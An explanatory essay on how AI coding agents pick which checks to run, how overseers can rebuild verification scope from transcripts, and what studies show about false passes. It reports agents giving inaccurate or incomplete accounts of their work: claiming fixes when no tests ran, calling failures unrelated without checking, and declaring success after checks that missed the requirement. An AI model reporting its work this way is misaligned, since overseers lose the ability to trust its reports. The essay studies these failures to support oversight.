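# When an AI agent chooses the scope of its own verification

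## Verification scope and who can set it

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it declares a task done. The agent usually also supplies the evidence that its code works. It picks the tests, runs them, reads the output and writes the closing message. The overseer is the person, team or outside software that assigns the task and is responsible for accepting the result. The overseer may see little besides the closing message, and that message's value as evidence depends on what the agent checked.

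Holloran (2026), a software developer who had by then run a fleet of coding agents for five months, describes in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* two agents that made the same change on the same day. Each rearranged the configuration of a project's continuous integration (CI), the shared system that runs a fixed list of checks on every proposed change. Each reported that the code scan was clean, that `test:ci` passed and that the work was ready for review. CI failed both changes within minutes. Both agents had renamed a job, which broke unit tests that read the CI configuration file and require particular job names.

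Both agents named `test:ci`, the script that CI uses, but Holloran does not record which command either ran. When he asked the first how it had verified the tests, it said it had read only the end of the output, so it may have run the right command and missed the failures. Another failure in the same fleet has a clearer cause. In two of his web applications, agents ran `npm run lint` but not `npm run lint:ci`, a separate audit for duplicated and overly complex code. The first command passed and the agents submitted their work, but CI runs the second command, which failed. This happened to two of the seven changes in one batch. Holloran attributes most of his false passes to agents that reported honestly but ran the wrong checks.

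### The loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent works. A program wrapped around the model sends it the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the program executes the command, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This loop can run for hundreds of rounds and ends when the model writes a message without calling another tool.

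That stopping rule does not refer to tests, so a session ends with a message whether the model ran every test in the project or none.

The program also keeps a full record of the session, called the transcript. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and verified, and in most sessions it is just the closing message.

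When asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Anthropic's guide says Claude decides what each step requires, and explains that "decides" refers to the model's reasoning. Just rerunning the tests requires Claude to decide which command to run, on what inputs, how much of the output to read, what to count as success, and whether to run it again after the next edit. Holloran's first agent misjudged how much output to read, and the `lint` agents chose the wrong command. Claude also decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that "Claude stops when the work looks done," and that without a check the agent can run, looking done is the only signal it has.

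*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a short annotated transcript in which an agent checks and corrects its work successfully. The task was to complete a proof in the language Coq that addition is commutative, and to compile it. The agent wrote a full proof, which was its candidate, meaning the first complete version that someone could judge against the task. The compiler reported an error in one branch, so the agent rewrote that branch, compiled the proof again without errors, and stopped. Compiling the proof was most of what the user had asked for, and few requests come with a check that fits so closely. Across ten agents, Luo and colleagues found that the agents ran some check on 99.53% of candidates, but the checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong ones.

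Those figures are based on a broad, sensible definition of a check, which is any action that yields evidence on whether the work meets a requirement. This includes running a test, compiling the program, querying a service or opening a finished file to inspect it, but not remarking that the code looks correct. A narrow check counts only for the property it checks.

### What a passing check covers

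Verification scope is the set of requirements, conditions and versions of the work that the checks cover. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) holds that a check's result is authoritative "only at its executed scope". Gao ties each item of evidence to a fingerprint of the source code, the check selected, the phase of the run, the operation exercised and the observation recorded.

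Conditions are the easiest part of a check's scope to overlook. One of Holloran's test suites passed all 3,933 tests locally, then failed twice in CI. The local machine ran version 24 of Node, the program that executes the code, but the project specified version 26, which was fast enough to expose a timing fault in how a cookie expired. In scientific software, the missing condition is more often an input. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers agents that write solvers for finite element analysis, which computes physical behavior by dividing an object into a mesh of small cells. One agent's solver passed the agent's own tests but failed an outside evaluator's case with a distorted mesh. Conditions can also change after the check. A security audit passed one of Holloran's changes at 03:13 and failed it at 03:20 with no new code, because someone had published a vulnerability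 notice in between.

The following example is invented. A team asks an agent to add a spreadsheet export of invoices to its billing program, with eight requirements:

1. The columns appear in a fixed order.
2. Dates follow one format.
3. Amounts carry two decimals.
4. Customer names that contain commas come through intact.
5. Users can export only their own invoices.
6. An empty date range gives a file with headings only.
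7. An export of 100,000 invoices finishes within a minute.
8. The existing PDF export works as before.

The project has 1,200 tests, including a file of 30 that the agent has just written for the export. The agent runs only that file. Its 30 tests cover the first three requirements and all pass, so the agent reports that the tests pass.

The scope here is three of the eight requirements, checked only on the small sample data that the 30 tests use. Running all 1,200 tests would add only the eighth requirement, because older tests cover the PDF export. Nobody has written a test for requirements four to seven. Neither the number of tests run nor the phrase "full suite" is therefore a good measure of scope.

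### Four other properties of a check

An overseer can learn from a check's scope what the check covered, but not whether it was any good or whether the agent described it fairly.

Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, recommends that the test that comes with a change should fail if the change is reverted. This rule weeds out tests that pass whatever the code does. But reverting the change checks the test against only one wrong program, the old one, and an agent's mistake usually produces a different one.

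Gao documents a case of this in Django, a framework for building websites. The part of Django that handles printed output did nothing when code called flush, which should send waiting text out immediately. Two attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder produced the same patch, which flushed after every write, but calling flush directly still did nothing. The official test writes a line, calls flush, writes again and then checks whether any flush reached the underlying output. The flushes after each write satisfied that check, so the bad patch passed, as did a correct repair, while the original code failed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the write and then called flush alone, the bad patch failed. The patch also caused a new error on outputs that accept writes but have no flush.

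A self-test is a check that an agent chose or wrote for its own work, and a false pass is a self-test that passes even though the work is wrong.

**Is it independent of the author's assumptions?** An agent that misreads a requirement will tend to write the same misreading into its tests. *VerifierBench* (2026), which had agents write programs to judge solutions to coding tasks, calls this pattern confirmatory self-testing. One such program treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. Every self-test that was supposed to pass supplied the argument, so more tests of that sort would not have exposed the error. In the invoice example, an agent that takes "their own invoices" to mean every invoice of the user's company could test the fifth requirement thoroughly and still get it wrong.

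Luo and colleagues use a stronger model to demonstrate good checking, and their instruction to it forbids taking the expected result from the code under test. The expected result should come from another source, such as a trusted tool, a second implementation or a property that follows from the task itself.

**Did it run on the final version?** A check's scope includes the version it ran on. Under the same instruction, evidence counts only if it dates from after the last relevant edit. If the agent runs its 30 tests, then tidies the date handling and submits, the tests passed on a version the team will never use.

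**Did the agent disclose its limits?** An agent that reports "I ran 30 export tests, covering column order, dates and amounts, and did not test permissions" may have checked no more than one that reports "tests pass", but its overseer is far better placed to see what remains untested. Holloran now makes his agents paste the literal summary line from the test runner, which they can't copy without finding the end of the run. This rule is useful and takes little effort, but it doesn't catch every problem. In the case of the two Node versions, the pasted line would have accurately shown 3,933 passes, and CI would still have failed the change. Some reports contradict the agent's own transcript, which is worse than being incomplete.

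### Hidden tests

Researchers use hidden tests to find out whether the work is right, regardless of what the agent checked. They keep these tests from the agent and run them after it submits. The common design comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and the changes that resolved them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes its two kinds of test. Tests for new behavior fail before the developers' change and pass after it. A test that already passed before the change could not show that the behavior had been added. Tests for existing behavior pass both before and after the change, so if one fails on the agent's work, the agent has broken something that used to work. In the invoice example, the first seven requirements call for tests of new behavior, and the PDF export calls for tests of existing behavior.

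An agent that tests only the feature it is working on has no way to notice when it breaks existing behavior. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests on real Python projects, with each request building on the code left from the previous one. The agent submitted its work when it believed it had met the request. A separate grader then ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, without giving the agent any feedback. Depending on the model, work on a later request broke a previously passing test in 23 to 43% of attempts, and that test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests.

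Hidden tests also have a scope, and it was Django's official test that let the bad flush patch through. OpenAI had enough doubts about SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same design, to audit it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an automated pipeline flags tasks with likely flaws and five experienced engineers review each flagged task. The company has also stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, so hiding the tests during the run no longer achieved much.

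In everyday work, the closest thing to a hidden test is CI, which usually isn't hidden. Holloran's agents could have opened the tests that caught them.

### Three ways to divide the choice

By default, the agent chooses the scope of verification. Anthropic's guide tells users that they need not specify which commands to run, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an ordinary session as ending when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The argument for this default is that the agent has just read the code and has a detailed view of what it touched, often a better one than the overseer's. But its choice of checks is not independent of the code, because the same reading of the request shapes both. In the invoice example, the agent's checks covered only three of the eight requirements.

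The overseer can set the scope instead. Holloran's standing brief now defines "checked" by the CI configuration and lists the commands to run, including `lint:ci`, `test:ci`, a type check and, for some changes, a full production build. His agents may no longer decide which checks are relevant. Several lines of the brief were prompted by specific past failures. The production build is included because an import that worked in development and in the tests broke when the real build moved files around. A list like this is good at catching failures that have happened before but poor at catching new kinds.

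An overseer can also choose a narrow scope. Rose (2025) changed *AGENTS.md*, the standing instructions for agents that work on Codex itself, to let them run individual tests or one component's tests freely but require them to ask before running the complete suite. Under that rule, the invoice agent could run its 30 tests without asking but would need permission to run all 1,200. Anyone who blames an agent for checking too little should first find out which tests it was allowed to run without asking.

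In the third arrangement, the overseer sets required checks, and the agent may add to them but not drop any. For the invoices, these might be all 1,200 tests plus at least one check for each of the eight requirements. If the agent notices while reading the data that some customer names contain line breaks, it can add a test for that. OpenAI's advice to Codex users fits this arrangement. It recommends stating in the prompt or standing instructions which test suites and checks a change needs. The required checks protect against an agent that overlooks a requirement, and the freedom to add more lets the agent use what it learned during the work. However, someone has to write the list, and every required check takes time even on small changes.

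Setting the scope does not ensure that the agent keeps to it. Anthropic describes the instructions in a project's standing file as advisory. An agent told to run `lint:ci` can still run only `lint`, and unless someone reads the transcript or reruns the checks, the overseer won't know that the agent has chosen its own scope.

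## Establishing from a transcript what was checked

An overseer can work out the verification scope from the transcript, without relying on the work report. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the point at which the agent completed its candidate.
2. List every later command whose output is evidence about the work.
3. Match each of those commands to the requirements it tests.
4. Strike out the checks that ran before the last edit.
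5. Write down the requirements that have no evidence left.

Suppose that, before writing any code, the invoice agent exported one invoice as a PDF to see how the existing export worked. It then wrote the spreadsheet export, which completed the candidate, and ran its 30 new tests, which all passed. Next it tidied the date handling. Finally, it printed the heading line of an exported spreadsheet, saw that the columns were in the right order, and reported that the tests pass.

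| Requirement | Evidence after the candidate | Evidence after the last edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Column order | 30 tests, heading line | Heading line | Checked |
| 2. Date format | 30 tests | None | Checked on an older version |
| 3. Two decimals | 30 tests | None | Checked on an older version |
| 4. Names with commas | None | None | Never checked |
| 5. Own invoices only | None | None | Never checked |
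| 6. Empty date range | None | None | Never checked |
| 7. 100,000 invoices in a minute | None | None | Never checked |
| 8. PDF export unchanged | None | None | Never checked |

The transcript shows that the agent checked the submitted version against one of the eight requirements. The early PDF export does not count as a check of the eighth, because the agent had not yet written anything that could break the export.

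### Reading the commands

Luo and colleagues count a complete program as a candidate even if it gives wrong answers and the agent later calls it a draft and rewrites it. They do not count a plan or a stub. The agent's statement that it has finished is only a clue, since it may come after several rounds of repair.

An overseer who lists the later commands also has to read their output. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a project whose standing instructions gave a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved. The command ran no tests, but the agents sent its output through `tail`, which prints only the last lines, and the shell reported the success of `tail` instead of the failure of the test runner. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. The agents usually noticed and recovered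 within a few commands, and nearly all of them still fixed the bug. But in those runs, an overseer who looked only at the command and its success code would have wrongly recorded that the first check tested the fix.

A test run can also stop before it reaches the tests. In one of Gao's Django cases, the agent's edit added an undefined name to a function that the test runner calls at startup. Neither of the two requested test suites ran any tests, yet the agent claimed a fix. Gao records such a result as unknown because the tests neither passed nor failed. When Gao restored the original function for startup only, both tests ran against the agent's code and failed.

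The opposite mistake is to overlook evidence of an error in the output of a command that succeeded. If an agent prints a file and its contents plainly break a requirement, Luo and colleagues count that as an exposed error, whether or not the agent noticed. If the invoice agent had printed ten lines instead of one, a customer name split across two columns would have shown that the fourth requirement was not met.

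An overseer should take the list of requirements from the original request, because a list built from the checks will omit any requirement that wasn't checked. A single command can cover several requirements or only part of one. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for agents that extend existing software, labels checks by whether they exercise all the acceptance criteria, some of them, only implementation details, or no behavior at all.

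Even when an agent runs the relevant test file and it passes, the patch may still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first self-test that passed in each of 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the test file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, and 72% of those patches passed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the project, or only its own script, 60% passed.

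Agents sometimes edit after their last check. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as repairing a game or a mobile app, with access to the code, screenshots and a mouse. Reviewers examined 116 sessions in which these agents had made substantive edits. The agent tried out the relevant behavior on screen after at least one edit in 79 sessions, but after the last edit in only 64. For the mobile tasks, those counts were 19 and 10.

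The mobile sessions with an on-screen check after the last edit succeeded 83.7% of the time, against 10.6% for those without. On the game tasks the difference was small, at 16.6% against 12.8%. These figures do not isolate the effect of checking, because easier tasks and better models could produce the same pattern, and the reviewers deliberately sampled both failures and successes. The reviewers' labels are still worth copying, because they included "unknown" for sessions where the reviewers could not answer a question from the transcript. For the check after the last edit, they used that label in 14 of the 116 sessions.

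Under Luo and colleagues' rule, only a *relevant* edit makes a check out of date. This is fairer in principle, since tidying the date handling is unlikely to change how many decimals an amount has. But somebody has to judge what the edit touched, and an agent with a mistaken view of the code will get that wrong. When rerunning the tests takes seconds, the stricter rule is better.

The saved transcript is also a better source than the agent's memory of the session. Terminus-2, the program that Luo and colleagues wrapped around every model they studied, shortens long sessions. According to Harbor's documentation, *Terminus-2*, when the model is running out of room for text, the program replaces the middle of the history with a summary and some questions and answers. An agent that writes its report after that relies partly on a summary of its own checks. The program also limits the terminal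 output shown to the model to 10,000 bytes, keeping the beginning and the end, according to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), so the model may never see a failure in the middle of a long test run.

### Replaying the session

The five steps establish what the agent checked, but not whether the work was correct at the time of the check. Luo and colleagues determined both. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands, and collected 2,669 transcripts.

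For each transcript, three models acted as judges and identified the command that completed the candidate. The researchers then started a fresh copy of the task's environment and replayed the recorded commands up to and including that one. This recreated the candidate as it stood before the agent had repaired anything. They ran the benchmark's official evaluator on it without showing the agent the result.

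Three facts then describe each session: whether the candidate was right, what the agent's first round of checks showed, and whether the final work was right. The first round runs from the first check after the candidate to the first change that the checks prompted. It can expose an error, expose none (a pass), or remain unresolved, for example because a check timed out. In the Coq proof described earlier, the candidate was wrong, the first round exposed an error, and the final result was right.

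Luo and colleagues define their measures as conditional probabilities. They average each model's three runs and then average across the ten models.

| Measure | Probability that... | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | the agent runs a check, given that it has a candidate | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Error detection rate | the checks expose an error, given a wrong candidate | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
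| Error-signal precision | the candidate is wrong, given that the checks expose an error | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Correct pass rate | the checks pass, given a right candidate | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Pass reliability | the candidate is right, given that the checks pass | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Repair success rate | the final work is right, given a wrong candidate and an exposed error | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

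The detection rate, which is the share of wrong work that the checks caught, is easy to confuse with pass reliability, the share of passing work that was right. An overseer who has only a pass to go on needs the second figure, which on average was little more than half. A failing check is much stronger evidence, since more than nine in ten error signals came from candidates that were wrong.

The agents repaired just under half of the errors they exposed. Across the ten models, repair success correlates strongly with final accuracy (r = 0.98), but the four most accurate models have the four lowest detection rates. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, exposed 69.75% of its wrong candidates and repaired 23.65% of those, while GPT-5.5 exposed 49.60% and repaired 75.46%. With only ten models, the correlation with repair may mean little more than that models which write better code also fix code better.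 Still, the figures are evidence against judging an agent by how many errors its checks find.

These figures describe the first round of checks, and agents often go on working after it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a correct candidate 40.61% of the time and a correct final result 77.15% of the time, a rise of about 37 percentage points. Multiplying its share of wrong candidates by its detection and repair rates (0.594 × 0.489 × 0.679) accounts for about 20 of those points. Most of the other 17 must come from wrong candidates that got through the first round and that the agent corrected later. So 51.52% is the chance that the candidate was correct when the agent's first checks found nothing wrong, which is when an agent in a hurry would stop. It is not the chance that submitted work is correct when the agent reports a pass.

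The 99.53% trigger rate may be partly due to Terminus-2, the program the models ran in. It requires the model to write an analysis and a plan on every turn, and to declare the task complete on two consecutive turns before the session ends, which gives the model an obvious occasion to look again. Luo and colleagues reply that the program's standing prompt never tells the model to test its work, and that their labels give no credit for merely declaring the task complete. Terminus-2 alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the rate, but how much it contributed is unknown because Luo and colleagues did not run the same models in a different program.

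### Why a pass means more from a stronger agent

How likely a passing candidate is to be correct depends on both the checks and how often the agent is right to begin with. At the average rates, an agent's checks pass 90.25% of its correct candidates and catch 61.43% of its wrong ones, so the remaining 38.57% get through.

Suppose 40 of its 100 candidates are right. About 36 of those pass, and so do about 23 of the 60 wrong ones. So 36 of the 59 that pass, or 61%, are right.

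Now suppose that 80 of the 100 are right. About 72 of those pass, along with about 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Now 90% of the work that passes is right, although the checks are no more accurate than before.

In general, if *p* is the share of right candidates, the chance that a passing candidate is right is

0.9025*p* / (0.9025*p* + 0.3857(1 − *p*)).

The same rule is simpler in odds. A right candidate is 0.9025 / 0.3857, or about 2.3, times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by that ratio. At 40% the odds are 2 to 3, and a pass raises them to about 3 to 2. A pass is therefore modest evidence, and most of the confidence in a strong agent's pass comes from the agent's record before it ran any check.

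This calculation treats averages across ten models as if they described one agent. It also assumes that every wrong candidate whose error wasn't exposed passed, so it counts unresolved checks as passes. That matters little, since only 0.64% of checking attempts were unresolved. Using averages could matter more, but the formula is accurate in the one case where it can be compared with a measurement. The ten models' candidates were right 31.93% of the time on average. For that rate, the formula gives a pass reliability of 52%, and the measured average is 51.52%.

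The effect is clearer in individual models. Qwen3.5-9B detected more of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, and a pass from its checks multiplied the odds that a candidate was right by about 3.1, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.5. The weaker model's checks were therefore better at separating right work from wrong. But only 12.02% of its candidates were right, compared with 49.24% for GPT-5.5. As a result, 29.75% of the candidates that Qwen3.5-9B passed were right, while the figure for GPT-5.5 was 64.21%. Qwen3.5-9B would not necessarily be good at checking GPT-5.5's work, because each model checked its own mistakes, and a weak model's mistakes may simply be easier to find.

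When an agent is right more often, a larger share of its error signals are false alarms. Error signals were correct 98.69% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 86.93% of the time for GPT-5.5.

How often an agent's work is correct depends on the task as well as the agent. An agent that gets 80% of small bug fixes right may get 40% of database migrations right, so the same passing tests should reassure its overseer much less about a migration. A team can estimate these rates for its own work by tracking how often CI or a reviewer accepts the agent's submissions for each kind of task.

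### How far to trust the labels

Three models judged the transcripts, and they often disagreed. They all chose the same location for the candidate in 74.29% of the transcripts that all three labeled, and gave the same account of the checks in 85.16%. A majority vote settled 96.03% of all transcripts, and one judge's answer decided the rest. Luo and colleagues tested the judges against 20 transcripts whose labels people had reviewed and corrected, and the judges got between 76.67% and 86.67% right. Twenty is a small sample for a study of 2,669 transcripts, and an error in locating the candidate changes which version the evaluator scores. One of the judges, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten models studied. The large gap between checking and detecting would remain even with a fair amount of mislabeling, but differences of a few points between models might not.

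A model will probably do some of the five steps better than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that overstep their limits, compared model judges with the majority label from three people on each of 200 cases. The judges agreed well with people on fairly local matters, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. Those judges were older models than the ones Luo and colleagues used. Still, the same difficulty affects the last of the five steps, because confirming that the agent never tested permissions takes the whole transcript, while a single command can show that it tested column order. It is safer to have the model quote the command and output for each row it fills in, and to search the transcript by hand for the rows it leaves blank.

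Replay also has gaps. Luo and colleagues submitted 2,549 candidates for replay, got a usable score for 2,498 of them (98%), and left out the rest. In 107 of the 2,669 transcripts, the agent produced no candidate to replay. This happened in about 15% of sessions with Qwen3.6-27B. The measures therefore leave out some of the agents' worst failures.

The definition of a check affects the results most. Narrow checks count, so an agent that lists a folder to confirm that its output file exists has checked its candidate, and the check passes if the file is there. That helps to explain how agents can check almost everything and still miss nearly four in ten wrong candidates. An error also counts as exposed if it appears in the output, even if the agent overlooks it, so some of the failed repairs may be errors that the agent never noticed. The labels also do not record whether the exposed error was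 the one that made the candidate wrong. If the invoice agent's tests had caught a badly formatted date while the export also included other users' invoices, Luo and colleagues would have scored the error as detected.

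## What coding agents check when the choice is theirs

Coding agents differ far more in how many tests they write than in how many problems they solve. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran in mini-SWE-agent, a small program that gives it little more than a command line. The standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but otherwise lets the model decide whether, when and how to test.

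| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in 12 of the 500 tasks and came within three percentage points of the best solve rate. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in almost every task, and its solve rate was eight points lower than GPT-5.2's. These models may also differ in general skill, but test writing varied little with success even within a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests in 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it failed.

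Chen and colleagues then reran all 500 tasks on four of the models with changed prompts, which brought the study to 5,000 runs. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. GPT-5.2 started writing tests in 93.2% of tasks and solved 359, the same number as before. Gemini solved 5 fewer, DeepSeek 9 fewer and Kimi 13 fewer, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Without new test files, Kimi read about half as much text per task, which roughly halved the cost of its input.

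The experiment varied only one kind of check, so it doesn't show that checking in general is a waste of money. Chen and colleagues counted new Python files with names like `test_export.py`. An agent can also check its work by running the project's existing tests or by trying out its fix with a few lines at the command line, and neither creates such a file. Agents in both groups could still run existing tests. SWE-bench draws on established projects such as Django, which have large test suites, so an agent working on them needs new tests less than one building something from scratch.

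The results also don't rule out a real loss. Kimi's 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better, and many teams would rather have the agent write a test file than lose six points. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so the results don't show how many of those outcomes would have changed even with the same prompt. Some of the original runs also used an older release of mini-SWE-agent.

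Many of the files were also not tests in the usual sense. A test normally contains assertions, which stop the program with an error if a condition is false, but the agents' files contained far more print statements, which only display a value. Claude Opus 4.5's test files averaged about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per task it solved, and MiniMax M2's averaged 40 and 5 per task it failed. Printing values is a sensible way to find out how unfamiliar code behaves, but the agent has to notice when a value is wrong.

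### Running tests and running the program

Newer models differ in their habits just as much. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used fixed rules to classify the commands in 143,209 sessions. They found 60 pairs of agents that ran in the same surrounding program and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. The agents in every pair differed measurably on at least two of six working habits, which included the number of test runs. When they split a single agent's repeated runs into two halves, the halves differed this much only 6.4% of the time.

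On one task that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts, Opus averaged 12.4 test runs and Sol 3.4. On another, an Opus session ended by running the relevant test file and the full test suite and checking the list of changed files, while a Sol session ended after one targeted test. Both agents' work was correct, but only the Opus session gave its overseer evidence that the rest of the project still worked.

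Turning up a model's reasoning effort does not necessarily make it test more. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 4.7 test runs at the lowest setting and 5.4 at the highest they used, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of sessions in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Such a review can reveal a forgotten file or a stray debugging line, but it does not establish that the code works.

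The program that runs the model also influences how much an agent checks. According to *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reconstruct moving scenes in code, Codex's built-in instructions for running without asking for approval tell the model to "proactively run tests, lint". A team that compares Codex with another product is therefore partly comparing the two products' instructions.

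Some agents never run the finished program. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build a small task-management server from a specification, 15 times each, and recorded whether they ran the demo script at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it in every attempt, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80%, GPT-5 in 53%, GPT-5-mini in 40%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. Gemini 2.5 Flash did run the compiler about twice per attempt, so it would count as having checked its work under Luo and colleagues' broad definition.

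Canedo proposes the demo rate as an objective sign of a model's capability. The evidence is mixed, since Haiku ran the demo much more often than GPT-5 but its results scored lower. The models are also older and were tested on a single task. Canedo is still right to conclude that code the agent never ran needs an outside check before anyone relies on it.

It is much less useful to know that an agent ran a check. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) reports on 3,600 attempts by ten agents at 45 difficult command-line tasks. The agents ran a validation command in 76.4% of successful attempts and 76.8% of failed ones. In 65.4% of the failures, the agent ran a check, read it as a pass and declared success. Park works for Turing, a company that builds training and evaluation data, and the tasks are the hardest of Turing's own set, so the failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary work. Those facts less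 easily explain why the agents checked about as often when they failed as when they succeeded.

### Passing self-tests on a growing feature

*FeatureArc* contains the most detailed evidence on how reliable a passing self-test is when the agent decides when to stop. Its researchers, most of them at Tencent, divided 73 features from the histories of real projects into 2 to 10 stages each, 263 in all. One feature begins with a command, `app.run()`, that starts a job and returns its identifier. The second stage adds a command that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third lets jobs accept files.

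At each stage, the agent receives a requirements document and a list of the names, inputs and error messages that the code must use. It works on its own earlier code in one continuous session and chooses which checks to run. When it finishes, the researchers run hidden tests of the new and existing behavior but never tell the agent the results. If a stage fails, its code stays in place and the next stage builds on it.

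Ten agents attempted every feature. They passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the completed features worked as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, passed the first stage 83.6% of the time, and 49.3% of its completed features worked as a whole.

The agent's last test command passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages. An overseer who learned that the agent's own tests had passed would have had almost no reason to become more confident. A pass multiplied the odds that the new behavior was right by about 1.1, compared with about 2.3 for the agents that Luo and colleagues studied.

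Timing probably explains much of that difference. Luo and colleagues looked at the first round of checks, while *FeatureArc* recorded the last test in the stage. By then an agent has usually fixed whatever its tests exposed, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that its tests cannot catch. An agent that keeps editing until its tests pass will nearly always end with passing tests, so the final pass carries little information. The tasks and definitions differ too, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable.

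Passing self-tests looked worst after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of them came with working new behavior. Most of this drop comes from the broken code underneath:

| Previous stage | Later stages that passed the hidden tests for new behavior | The same, counting only stages that ended on a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In either row, the self-test changes the figure by one or two points, while the previous stage's result changes it by almost 50. An overseer who can run outside tests after only some stages should therefore run them early.

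The last self-test failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. The agent had first run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

Some of these explanations were probably right. The hidden tests for new behavior passed in 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing self-test. The agents also worked without internet access, so a test that needed a network connection would have failed whatever they wrote. But an agent could check its explanation with a couple of commands, by setting its changes aside and running the test again. After the first stage, this check is not conclusive, because the starting code includes the agent's own earlier work, and a failure that was already there may be a bug the agent introduced in an earlier stage.

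Three models labeled these sessions, including Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, which was also one of the ten agents. A researcher labeled a sample of 180 stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on the last test result 91.1% of the time.

### Conditions that no test tried

The most common weakness is a test that covers the right function under too few conditions. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the study of finite element solvers, found coverage gaps in 73.1% of the 249 sessions in which the agent submitted wrong code. The agent whose solver failed on a distorted mesh, for example, had tested it only on a perfect cube. Three models assigned the labels, and a fourth decided the 145 cases in which they disagreed. The study did not label successful sessions, so it can't show how often agents leave the same gaps but still submit correct code.

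Repeating a test does not widen its scope. In one case Park describes, a program divides its data into chunks and assigns them to parallel tasks, and its output must not depend on which task gets which chunk. The agent ran the program 100 times and correctly reported that all 100 outputs were identical, but every run had used the same assignment. When the evaluator changed the assignment, the output changed.

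In another of Park's cases, a database keeps several copies of its data. When someone deletes an entry, the database must keep a record of the deletion, because a copy that missed it could otherwise restore the old value. The agent's code never checked that record. In its closing message, the agent reported that all 14 end-to-end tests had passed, with the same output five times in a row, but no test included a copy that had missed a deletion.

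Agents also test general properties instead of the required result. This weakness appeared in 70.3% of the finite element failures, often together with a coverage gap. In one session, GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and that an object responded correctly when moved as a rigid body, and took this as proof that its solver was correct. Many incorrect solvers also have these properties. The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it checked only that the exported file opens in a spreadsheet program and has the expected number of rows.

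Skipping a check is hardest to excuse when the request states the exact figure to test. One of Park's forecasting tasks set a limit on the forecast's error. The agent reported 2,400 rows, no missing values and "sensible levels", but never calculated the error. Missed numerical targets made up 22.1% of the 2,980 failures that Park attributes to the agents. In 77% of these missed-target failures, the agent claimed success after a check passed, a higher rate than for any other group of failures.

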